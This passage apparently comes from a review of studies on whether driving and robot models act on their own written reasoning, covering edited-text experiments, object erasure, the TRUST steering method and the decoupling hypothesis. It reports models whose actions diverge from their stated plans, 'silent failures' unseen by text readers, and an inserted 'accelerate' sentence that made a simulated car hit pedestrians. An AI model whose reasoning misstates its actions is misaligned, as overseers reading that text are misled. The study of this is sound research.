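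Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem with ORION by replacing all of its written answers. On an empty road in a simulator, they inserted text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, each with an instruction to slow down and stop. ORION's predicted path became about 0.2 metres longer at three seconds. When the simulated car drove with these texts, its average speed rose from 6.45 to about 8.2 metres per second. The word "depicts", which ORION often uses to describe a scene, shortened the path by 3.7 metres when it was repeated 150 times in each answer. ORION's trajectory therefore depends on the text, but in a way that nobody could predict by reading it.

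In the same simulator, telling Alpamayo 1.5 to stop for a pedestrian shortened its path by 0.35 metres at two seconds, and telling it to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Manalu and colleagues also found that the meaning of the text mattered when they used real recordings in the format the model was built for, so the simulator's unfamiliar images can't fully explain the effect. Karnik and colleagues report that steering this model's reasoning made its trajectories more accurate.

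Both studies found weaker effects in the older Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. In the recorded scenes, only the rewritten decision moved its trajectory much, and in the simulator the braking texts shortened its path by 0.04 to 0.07 metres. The reason for the difference is unclear. Manalu and colleagues write that the two versions differ only in reinforcement learning, whereas Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. In a human evaluation by Foutter and colleagues, reinforcement learning often improved the Alpamayo models' trajectories while their reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

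### A conflicting result from one scene

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) found that the reasoning text had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory in the one scene tested, where the car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five texts, one each for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five trajectories stayed close together, even after the researchers hid both the camera images and the car's recent motion. OpenREAD, another driving model, showed the same pattern when it had images, but its trajectories spread out without them.

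One scene can't support a general claim about the model. If the trajectory doesn't change in one randomly chosen scene, the true share of scenes in which it would change could still be as high as 95%, at the 95% confidence level. Inserting five texts and hiding different inputs doesn't add any scenes. At an open junction with a green light, the images also strongly favour one course.

Chembu and colleagues reasonably present the probe as an existence proof for this scene, but they also conclude that Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory module never reads the reasoning, which the larger experiments contradict. Chembu and colleagues classified the results by how far the plotted curves spread apart, and shifts of around half a metre, like those Manalu and colleagues measured, would be hard to see on such a plot. The probe also lacks a condition in which text is known to affect Alpamayo 1.5, so a technical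 failure to insert the text would have produced the same result. OpenREAD's curves did spread apart when the images were removed, which rules out such a failure for that model.

*CausalDriveBench* also includes a much larger test of 1,000 cases, in which the prompt asks a model to plan for a changed situation, such as if a light had been red. ORION again responded less than Alpamayo 1.5. Its trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, compared with 34.0% for Alpamayo 1.5. Because the test changes the prompt, it measures how a model responds to instructions rather than to its own text plan.

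### Removing the stated reason from the images

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object a model had given as its reason. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They left out ORION because DriveLM scenes rarely contain a single object that explains the manoeuvre and can be removed. To choose the editing software, they had five people rate samples for realism and for traces of the object. The best program averaged 4.6 out of 5.

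When the models ran again on the edited images, none of the new texts treated the removed object as present, so the reasoning does respond to what the cameras show. But the trajectory didn't always carry out the newly stated manoeuvre. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of these failures but no rate, so it isn't clear how common they are.

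In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) changed the images more crudely. They ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips, then blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of their area. Both the text and the trajectory changed in 221 of the 265 valid runs, and only the trajectory changed in 38 (14%). The researchers call these 38 silent failures because a person reading the text would not notice the change in the car's behaviour.

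That name is sometimes too harsh, because a text such as "keep lane" can remain accurate after the trajectory changes slightly. The other 221 runs are not necessarily faithful, because the blurred images may have changed the text and the trajectory separately. The text also changed in 88 of the 100 clips when the researchers changed only the random seed.

Their formal definition has a similar problem. It treats a model as perfectly faithful if

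I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

where R is the reasoning, T the trajectory and X the input. This means that once the scene is known, the text reveals nothing more about the trajectory. The car described earlier, which writes "brake" but brakes because of the camera image, would meet this condition.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested the same model in 1,996 scenarios with eight kinds of sensor disturbance. The model's trajectories deviated 5.3 times more when the text also changed, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026). A changed text is therefore a useful warning sign, even if the disturbance affected the text and the trajectory separately.

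### Stated and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues also checked how often the trajectory ended on the side stated in the unedited text. The gap in the table is the sideways distance between the median endpoints after "left" and after "right".

| Model and dataset | Scenes with a stated side | Ended on that side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) | not given |
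| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) | 0.01 m |

ORION named a side too rarely for a conclusion. The results for both Alpamayo models are close to what coin tosses would give.

AutoVLA is therefore consistent but has little content sensitivity, while Alpamayo 1.5 has more content sensitivity but poor consistency on this measure. AutoVLA looks better than Alpamayo 1.5 when the models are judged by their logs, but worse when they are judged by how they respond to edited texts. Nguyen and colleagues found the same reversal between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5.

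AutoVLA's trajectory may match its text so often because the model receives a driving instruction along with its images. An instruction to turn left can lead to both text about turning left and a left turn.

The text may mainly affect speed, which would explain how Alpamayo 1.5 can respond to meaning and still so often fail to move to the side it states. Many of the edits changed a decision about stopping, slowing or speeding up, and a car that brakes later ends up metres further along the same lane. The average displacement doesn't distinguish this from a sideways shift.

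### Small nudges on curved roads

The endpoint rule works for a turn at a junction, but it can misjudge a small movement within a lane. An Alpamayo trajectory has 64 points over 6.4 seconds, in coordinates based on the car's own position, as *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains. On a curved road, a car that stays exactly in its lane still moves sideways in these coordinates. If it travels a distance s along a bend of radius R, the sideways displacement is approximately

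y ≈ s² / (2R)

At 10 metres per second, the car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. Over that distance, y is about 2 metres on a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. Suppose the model writes "nudge left" on a road that bends to the right, and the car moves half a metre to the left within its lane. Its endpoint is still about 1.5 metres to the right of its initial heading, so the rule counts a contradiction although the car did what the text stated.

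Straight roads can cause the same error. If the car starts out pointing one degree away from the road's direction, following the road for 64 metres displaces it 1.1 metres sideways. If the car nudges around an obstacle and returns to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds, the endpoint shows no sign of the nudge.

A model could therefore carry out every nudge it states and still score close to 50%. The tiny gap between median endpoints is harder to explain this way. Bends to the left and right should roughly cancel out over many scenes, so half-metre nudges in each direction should leave a gap of about a metre. But the measured gap is also uncertain. If endpoints had a standard deviation of 5 metres, the gap would have a standard error of about 1 metre with 155 scenes. The result does not show that Alpamayo 1.5 ignores its stated direction.

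It also isn't directly comparable with AutoVLA. A 7-metre gap suggests that AutoVLA's texts on DriveLM often described turns or lane changes, which the endpoint rule handles well.

Yu and colleagues confirmed that raw coordinates are misleading. They collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged by hand whether each text was accurate, safe and coherent. Of the 100 texts that passed, 74 matched their trajectories. They then asked four AI judges to find the mismatches. The judges' F1 scores were 0.56 to 0.62 with only raw coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received the car's position relative to its lane.

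The 74% figure covers all kinds of manoeuvre, including following the lane, and leaves out texts that misdescribed the scene. Only 16 of the 42 texts about lane changes passed that check, so the sample contains relatively few of the disputed sideways movements. The figure is therefore not a corrected version of the 46% from Manalu and colleagues. Applying the lane-based method to the 155 scenes would show how many of the 84 apparent contradictions are real.

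### Stopping and slowing down

For Alpamayo-R1, Mayumu and colleagues report almost the opposite of what Manalu and colleagues found. The trajectory always matched the text when the text mentioned a nudge or keeping the lane. Agreement was lower for changes of speed, at 69.0% for slowing down and 62.1% for stopping. Mayumu and colleagues suggest that the model's trajectory module handles sideways movement well but has no explicit way to commit to a speed.

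The contrast with the 49% in the endpoint test makes this explanation doubtful. The studies used the same model and recordings from the same collection, but different rules. Mayumu and colleagues searched the text for keywords and compared the trajectory with fixed thresholds. They don't report how many nudges the 100% is based on.

The rule for stopping may also be too strict. It requires the car to be moving at less than 0.5 metres per second at the end of the trajectory. A car braking for a distant red light may need longer than the trajectory's 6.4 seconds to stop, and would then fail the test even though it was following the text.

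The study's main result is a mean consistency of 48.3%, which is lower than the rate for any of the four manoeuvres above. Yet the researchers count only 78 mismatches in 300 runs, or 26%. The average probably includes low scores for runs that the rules could not classify, so it shouldn't be read as the share of trajectories that matched their text.

Nguyen and colleagues compared stated and actual changes of speed in the simulator. For Alpamayo 1.5, the two agreed 96% of the time when a car blocking the lane was more than 20 metres away, but 13% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, often because the model's own car had already slowed to a crawl. When a pedestrian was standing in the lane, they agreed at least 99% of the time at every distance. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, the model held its speed in all but one of 2,125 measurements, although its stated plan was to accelerate in more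 than half of them and to slow down in the rest.

| Model | Study | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Manalu and colleagues | Stated side and endpoint | 46% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yu and colleagues | Any manoeuvre, judged by people, reliable texts only | 74% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nguyen and colleagues | Change of speed, by scenario and distance | 13–100% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Manalu and colleagues | Stated side and endpoint | 49% |
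| Alpamayo-R1 | Mayumu and colleagues | Nudging or keeping the lane | 100% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Mayumu and colleagues | Slowing down; stopping | 69%; 62% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Nguyen and colleagues | Change of speed, by scenario and distance | 40–100% |

Consistency rates vary so widely that a single rate for either model means little without the manoeuvre, the rule and the kind of scene. Apart from the single-scene probe, the studies agree more closely on which models respond to the meaning of edited text.

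### What recorded scenes leave out

Manalu, Mayumu, Chembu and their colleagues all tested models on recorded scenes, where the car never drives the predicted trajectory and the next camera image comes from the recording. They therefore could not observe how a small change affects the model's later camera images, text and actions.

These effects can build up as the car drives. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5's predicted path shortened by 0.39 metres at two seconds. With that sentence inserted at every step, the simulated car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. An effect can also reverse. Text telling ORION to accelerate lengthened its predicted path by 0.17 metres, but a car driving with this text was slightly slower than usual.

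Recordings may also make the text look less important than it is. The model receives the car's recent motion from the recorded drive. If the driver had already begun to brake, the model can infer the decision from the falling speed, and the text adds little. The text could matter more earlier, before the decision affects the car's motion.

A recording also can't show whether a wrong text would cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted a sentence telling Alpamayo 1.5 to accelerate because the road was clear. Without the inserted sentence, the car stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but never hit a stopped car that filled the lane.

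The researchers infer that the text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous. Four trials per condition are too few to distinguish the results for the two pedestrian positions, but the difference between the pedestrians and the stopped car is clearer. Even if the unfamiliar images strengthened the effect, the crashes show that a trajectory that depends on the text is also affected by the text's mistakes. ORION responds only weakly to the text's meaning, which protects it from some of these mistakes but also makes the text a poor explanation of how it drives.

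## Does correcting the text correct the behaviour?

Inserting a wrong sentence made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians in simulation. Correcting a wrong sentence should improve behaviour if the model acts on the meaning of its text and the correction adds information that the model doesn't already get from another source. Experiments with robots suggest that the instruction or the camera often already provides the information in the correction.

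### Human feedback to a robot arm

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to write a text plan before acting, in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The plan restates the task, lists the steps, names the current subtask, gives a movement such as "move left", and ends with the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects. On some of the hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup, the robot succeeded 32% of the time.

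The researchers then let a person interrupt each attempt once, with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the text plan to fit the remark, and the robot used the rewritten plan for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X, two robot models that write no text plan, improved less when given the same kind of feedback through their instructions.

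The person contributed a lot to this result by noticing the error, choosing when to intervene and supplying the missing information. The experiment doesn't show how much a rewritten plan would help without a person doing this.

The training data probably made this robot unusually responsive to its text. The researchers derived each movement description from the robot's recorded motion over the next four steps, so the text contained a good deal of information about the action that the image and instruction did not. They still warn that the model could write one plan and then do something else.

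### The right reasoning with the wrong instruction

DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before each block of ten actions, normally gets the goal from its instruction and repeats it in its reasoning. To separate the effects of the two, Trinh and colleagues made the instruction and the reasoning state different goals. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that can all be done in the same scene, which contains a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and a few other objects. The camera image therefore can't show which task the robot should do.

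A program replaced the object names in a text with other names, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers ran 600 episodes for each combination of instruction and reasoning.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Right | The model's own, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
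| Wrong | Right | 59.3% |

To obtain the right reasoning, they had the model write it from the right instruction and the current image. They then gave the model this reasoning with the wrong instruction and had it compute the actions. The right instruction could therefore affect the actions only through the reasoning.

Supplying the right reasoning raised success by 47.8 points. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 points (putting the wine bottle on the rack) and 87 points (turning on the stove). The wrong reasoning was also fluent text from the same model, so this is good evidence that the robot's behaviour depends on the content of the reasoning. The inserted reasoning had an extra pair of markers around it, which may have changed the size of the effect. But the markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the robot switched to the right task.

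The researchers hypothesised that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. Before running this last combination, they predicted that success would be only 5 to 15 points lower than with everything correct. It was 38.0 points lower, which refuted the hypothesis under the rules they had set in advance.

A wrong instruction lowered performance by 38.0 points when the reasoning was right, while wrong reasoning lowered it by 20.8 points when the instruction was right. The researchers had expected the wrong instruction to do less harm. The comparison is weak because it rests on ten tasks, and the program replaced names once per task in the instruction but at every step in the reasoning. Part of the 38-point drop may also come from the conflict between the two texts.

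It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from adding the right reasoning and how much from removing the wrong reasoning. A test with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate the two. Removal alone might have helped on some tasks, because the program changed only the object names. For example, "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains a verb that fits only one of the ten tasks. Removal alone is less likely to explain the rise in success from 0% to 72% on putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, because another task also involves putting something there.

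Success rates are also an imperfect measure of whether a robot follows its text. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six versions of robot models an empty instruction. All six started moving in every episode, and five often completed some task. DeepThinkVLA may behave similarly, since it put the bowl on the plate in 48% of episodes where both texts were wrong.

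Trinh and colleagues looked more closely at five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the reasoning named something else. In two of them, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it. In the other three, the reasoning named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there, and the robot turned on the stove. The model may fall back on its instruction when the reasoning names an object that isn't in the scene, but five episodes of one task are too few to be sure.

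### When corrected reasoning made no difference

Karnik and colleagues tested the same model with the right instruction and changed only the reasoning. They ran the same 100 episodes under eight conditions.

| Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Claims about what the gripper is holding inverted | 87% |
| Claims about object identity changed | 87% |
| Claims about position changed | 88% |
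| Intended action inverted | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. If the robot had consistently carried out the written action, changing "grasp" to "release" should have ruined many episodes. As described earlier, these edits often changed the gripper command, but not in a way that matched the new text.

### Explaining the difference

Part of the explanation is that Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that their model hardly needs its reasoning when it has the correct instruction. When they replaced the reasoning with placeholders, success on LIBERO-Goal fell only from 96.8% to 96.0%. Corrected reasoning can't help much if the robot does almost as well without any.

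Yin and colleagues suggest that the model uses coherent reasoning when it is present and otherwise relies on learned links between images and actions. But in LIBERO-Goal the image doesn't reveal the task, so the model must also be relying on the instruction.

But even with the right instruction, wrong reasoning lowered the success rate from 97.3% to 76.5%. The choice of tasks matters too. In LIBERO's three other suites, the scene reveals more about what to do. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell after each of three changes to the reasoning, always with the right instruction.

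| Suite | What the robot needs from language | Object names replaced (Trinh and colleagues) | Random text (Yin and colleagues) | Placeholders (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself | 19.3 | 36.6 | 0.8 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Long | Little, as the scene usually fixes the task | 4.7 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

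Wrong reasoning hurt performance mainly on LIBERO-Goal. Karnik and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, which takes tasks from all four LIBERO suites and varies the lighting, textures and surrounding objects. Averaging over the suites would have diluted any effect on the Goal tasks.

A rough calculation shows how much. In the main LIBERO-Plus test by Karnik and colleagues, 25.8% of the episodes came from Goal, 24.2% from Spatial, and 25.0% each from Object and Long. If the 100 episodes had the same mix, the losses that Trinh and colleagues measured would give an average loss of

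0.258 × 19.3 + 0.242 × 6.2 + 0.250 × 3.2 + 0.250 × 4.7 ≈ 8.5 points

With only 100 episodes, a loss of that size would be hard to detect. For changed object identities, Karnik and colleagues report a gain of 1 point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7. The expected loss of 8.5 points falls slightly outside this interval. The mix of tasks and the small sample therefore explain much of the conflict, but perhaps not all.

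The kind of edit probably explains some of the rest. Trinh and colleagues found that replacing every object name in the reasoning did more damage than shuffling its sentences, reversing direction words or inserting random tokens. Karnik and colleagues mostly edited claims about the gripper, positions or the intended action, and left the reasoning unchanged where it contained no claim of the relevant kind.

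The random text in the table would lower success by about 12 points on the same mix of tasks, but gibberish had no detectable effect in the test by Karnik and colleagues, where the interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 9. Yin and colleagues describe their text only as randomly generated, so it may have contained readable phrases that misled the model. The model may have treated gibberish much like missing text.

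These results most plausibly mean that DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning mainly to choose an object. Its cameras already show whether the gripper is holding something, so correcting the reasoning on that point adds little information. A correction should help most when the reasoning names the wrong object and the instruction doesn't make clear which object is right. Such cases seem to be rare in ordinary use, because the model's own statements about object identity were right in 94.4% of the traces that Karnik and colleagues checked. Repeating their edits on LIBERO-Goal with a wrong instruction would test this interpretation.

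### A robot that names one hand and uses the other

A test of another robot model, Galaxea's G0.5, also found that the model can follow its unchanged instruction over edited text. G0.5 controls two arms. It writes a plan such as "reach for the door handle with the right gripper", then a token that selects an arm, then tokens for the movement. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) examined 35 situations in which the model would normally reach with the hand named in its instruction.

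Researchers left the instruction unchanged and forced the model's plan to name the other hand. The model reached with that hand in only 2 of the 35 cases, or 3 when they also forced the arm token. When they instead changed the instruction and let the model write its own plan, it reached with the other hand in 10.

With the forced plan and arm tokens still in place, the researchers then replaced part of the model's stored memory of its prompt with the memory from a prompt that named the other hand. The model reached with the other hand in 21 cases. This suggests that the remembered instruction had kept the model using the original arm.

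The instruction doesn't always override the plan, however. G0.5 is probably based on Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model without robot training. The researchers gave that model a written task in which it had to move a marker left or right, and forced its plan to name the opposite direction to the instruction. The model followed the plan in 192 of 200 trials. Robot training may have weakened the plan's influence, or moving an arm may depend less on text than writing a row of digits does. G0.5 couldn't do the written task, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The robot results are also based on computed movements that the researchers didn't run on a real robot.

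### Steering the reasoning as the model writes it

In the experiments above, researchers or a chatbot replaced text that the model had finished writing. Karnik and colleagues also developed TRUST, a method that corrects reasoning while the model is writing it. A second model sees the same images and the reasoning so far, and estimates the probability that the finished reasoning will be correct.

To train this second model, the researchers sampled six reasoning traces per scene and kept the scenes whose traces contradicted each other. Claude Opus 5 then judged whether each trace described the scene correctly and whether it proposed a suitable action. This produced about 49,000 training traces for driving and 47,000 for the robot arm.

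TRUST intervenes when the estimated probability falls below a threshold. It takes the ten most likely next tokens and scores each one. The score g(w) is the log-odds that the reasoning will turn out correct if token w comes next, and ḡ is the average over the ten. If p(w) is the original probability of the token, the new probability is proportional to

p(w) · exp(β · [g(w) − ḡ])

The constant β sets the strength of the steering and was 10 for the robot arm. Suppose the model gives "holding" a probability of 70% and "approaching" 10%, but "approaching" scores 0.3 higher. TRUST multiplies the odds of "approaching" over "holding" by e³, or about 20, so "approaching" becomes nearly three times as likely as "holding".

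TRUST made DeepThinkVLA's reasoning much more accurate. Claims about what the gripper was holding went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and statements of the intended action from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus hardly changed, at 78.9% without TRUST and 78.3% with it.

With 1,509 episodes, this test provides much stronger evidence than the 100-episode comparison. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. These counts give a 95% interval of about −2.2 to +1.0 percentage points for the change in success rate, which rules out all but a very small average benefit. The result fits the idea that the model uses its reasoning mainly to choose an object, because TRUST didn't improve claims about object identity.

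### Can ten actions show whether a robot follows its text?

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether DeepThinkVLA's gripper movements matched its reasoning. About 81% of the reasoning traces included an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten actions, the gripper moved in the intended direction in 9.0% of these cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, it moved no more than 2 millimetres.

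Ten actions are often too few to show a grasp, so the last figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the robot ignores its text. To prepare the training data, Yin and colleagues split each demonstration wherever the gripper opened or closed, and had a model write the next subtask for the frames in between. "Pick up the bowl" is therefore the right text during the whole approach, although the gripper closes only at the end.

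In a side experiment with LIBERO demonstrations, Yin and colleagues recorded the gripper's position every ten steps, which gave eight points per episode. To move one object, the gripper must close once and open once. If an episode has about eight blocks of ten actions, the gripper would move in roughly two of them, or 25%. Karnik and colleagues observed movement in 23.9% of cases, so a robot that carried out every stated grasp could produce a similar figure.

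The short window doesn't explain why the gripper moved the wrong way more often than the right way, but mistaken text may. In one example from Karnik and colleagues, the model wrote that it was holding a moka pot and would put it on the stove, but its gripper was empty. The sensible next movement was to close the gripper on the pot, which would contradict the stated intention. If such cases are common, the robot was often right not to follow its text.

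The results with TRUST support this explanation. Movements that matched the text rose from 9.0% to 14.0%, and contradictory movements fell from 14.9% to 10.4%, while the share of cases with any movement stayed at about 24%. The text may have come to match what the gripper would have done anyway. Checking the gripper's next movement, however many blocks later it occurs, would better test whether a stated grasp leads to a grasp.

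### Fewer collisions on hard drives

TRUST had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model whose trajectory responded to edited reasoning in the tests by Manalu and colleagues. It raised the share of reasoning traces judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. The model used as the judge had also labelled the training data, but the share also rose on 100 scenes with a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

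In one example, correcting the model's reasoning improved its predicted path. As the car approached a left turn, the reasoning cited a green light for traffic going straight and gave a plan to accelerate, although the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow and a plan to stop, the car slowed down. The closest of its six predicted paths was then 2.0 metres from the recorded path on average, down from 8.8 metres.

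The researchers then had the model drive through 888 simulated clips based on real recordings. They also report results for 300 hard clips, in which the car without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. The collision rate on these hard clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

The published averages also make it possible to work out, by subtraction, what happened in the other 588 clips.

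| Clips | Collisions without TRUST | Collisions with TRUST | Largest distance from recorded path without TRUST (average) | Largest distance with TRUST (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hard clips | 46 | 32 | 67.3 m | 59.6 m |
| Other 588 clips | 98 | 104 | 8.0 m | 9.5 m |
| All 888 clips | 144 | 136 | 28.0 m | 26.4 m |

The car did somewhat worse on the other clips. Some of this pattern would arise even if TRUST had no effect, because the researchers picked the hard clips for their bad first runs, and some of those runs were probably unlucky. A second run would tend to go better on those clips and worse on clips where the first run was lucky. The results for all 888 clips avoid this problem. The average largest distance across them fell by 5.9%, which is statistically significant, but the drop from 144 to 136 collisions is not.

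Still, selection doesn't easily explain the fall from 46 to 32 collisions, because the researchers selected clips by distance, not collisions. They also tried a simpler method, where the model wrote four complete traces and used the one that TRUST's second model rated highest. With that method, the car still had 46 collisions on the hard clips. The reduction with TRUST is therefore encouraging, but it needs repeating on clips chosen in advance.

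### Does the car brake when the text calls for it?

To connect the better driving to the text, Karnik and colleagues counted statements about braking on the hard clips. TRUST raised the count from 2,701 to 6,066. The total change in speed after these statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second, which they interpret as evidence that the car acts on its reasoning.

Dividing the totals by the number of statements gives a less impressive result:

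8.4 / 2,701 ≈ 0.003 m/s

24.0 / 6,066 ≈ 0.004 m/s

The car therefore slowed by an average of only 3 or 4 millimetres per second after each statement. If the totals are averages per clip, the figures are 300 times larger, at about 0.9 and 1.2 metres per second, which would be noticeable braking. Either way, the slowing per statement rose by only 27%, while the number of statements more than doubled. Most of the increase in the total therefore came from the model writing about braking more often.

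The measure has other weaknesses. It compares the car's speed at the time of the statement with the lowest of three readings over the next second, so small fluctuations can look like braking. As in the earlier simulator tests, the car may also have already stopped when the text calls for braking.

The car's overall speed is more informative. On average, the car drove 2.57 metres per second faster than the recorded drive without TRUST, and 2.27 metres per second faster with it. TRUST changes only the reasoning, so the slower driving probably came from the corrected text. The reduction of 0.3 metres per second is small, but it is consistent with the text calling for braking more often.

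## Why do outputs depart from the text?

Driving models may gain little from their text if their other inputs already predict the next few seconds well. Robots often have a similar shortcut, since they can infer the task from a familiar scene. A model may also depart from its text because it lacks the skill to carry it out, or because the text is vague or out of date.

### Shortcuts in driving

Song and colleagues trained their driving models on DriveMind, a dataset built on recorded human driving. Each sample has camera images of the current moment and text giving the car's speed, its last three seconds of movement and its next navigation point. The model writes its reasoning, then the car's positions over the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training samples with access to the human driver's future path, but was instructed to write as if the future were unknown.

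The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that reads images and text. They gave each version different information and tested it on 14 types of scene. The open-loop score measures how closely the predicted path matches the human driver's, and the closed-loop score measures how well a simulated car drives.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error |
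|---|---|---|---|
| Record, images and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| Record and images | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| Record only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Images and reasoning, record without past movement | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Images and reasoning, record without past movement or speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| Images and reasoning, no record | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

Results were similar for two other models, LLaVA-1.6 and OmniDrive. The reasoning and the images were no more valuable in harder scenes, such as turns and lane changes, where the model with only the record scored 91.5 and the model with everything scored 91.3.

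Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the planned path. They call this the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*.

The large drop without the record is weaker support for this than it looks. Even a model that followed its reasoning perfectly would need the car's speed to predict its position three seconds later, and the images don't show speed because they capture a single moment. The third row of the table is better evidence, because a model with neither images nor reasoning was off by only 0.32 metres on average, which left very little for the text to improve.

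The researchers also tested whether other kinds of training would make the plan depend on the reasoning. One model first learned to write reasoning, then to plan from its own reasoning and the usual input. It scored 91.6 with the record and 49.6 without it, much like the original models.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right answer format. The open-loop score of the model with reasoning went from 92.56 to 92.25. Another reward favoured reasoning that mentioned the traffic lights, signs and road users in the scene. The models learned to mention most of them, but their paths still depended heavily on the record. When the researchers added a false sideways velocity to the record, equal to 10% of the car's speed, one model's endpoint moved by 5.8 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would have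 carried the car.

None of these rewards depended on whether the path matched the text. The experiments show that rewarding good paths and good descriptions doesn't make the two match, but they didn't test whether rewarding the match directly would. Even that may not be enough, since Karnik and colleagues report that reinforcement learning intended to tie DeepThinkVLA's actions to its reasoning did not make the robot carry out corrections consistently.

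The attention analysis also only partly supports the hypothesis. The planned path's tokens attended more to the reasoning than to the record in the early layers (17% against 12%) and middle layers (21% against 18%), and more to the record only in the final layer. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of reasoning and planning as "almost entirely disconnected", although attention can't establish whether the path causally depends on the reasoning.

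Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models doesn't test how a single model uses its text. Swapping the stated decision did test this, and it barely changed the planning score. But that score is very tolerant. Its limit on the average distance from the human's path is 8 metres, and a prediction counts as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres off. In the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, editing the reasoning moved the paths by well under a metre on average, and shifts of that size would rarely affect the score.

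The closed-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, also hardly changed after the swap. So the model probably didn't carry out the substituted decisions, but its text may still have had a small influence. The hypothesis therefore fits these models fairly well, but not all driving models, since Alpamayo 1.5's path does respond to the meaning of its text.

### Text as a training aid

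Learning to write text can improve a model even if its outputs don't depend on that text. To learn to write "the carrot is to the left of the gripper", a network has to develop internal features that encode where the carrot is. Those features can then help it predict movements, even when it writes nothing.

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tests this explanation against two others. The text might make the task easier to learn by breaking it into steps, or it might help only because extra tokens give the network more computation. The researchers trained robot models on the same demonstrations in different ways and compared their success rates on 90 simulated tasks. They also tested four of the models on a real robot arm.

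| Training | Text before acting? | Simulated tasks | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning, then actions | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Same, with reasoning left out of some examples | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning first, actions in a later phase | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning and actions as separate tasks, mixed together | No | 69.3% | not tested |
| Reasoning supplied, but the model doesn't learn to write it | No | 70.3% | not tested |
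| 100 meaningless extra tokens | Only those tokens | 63.9% | not tested |

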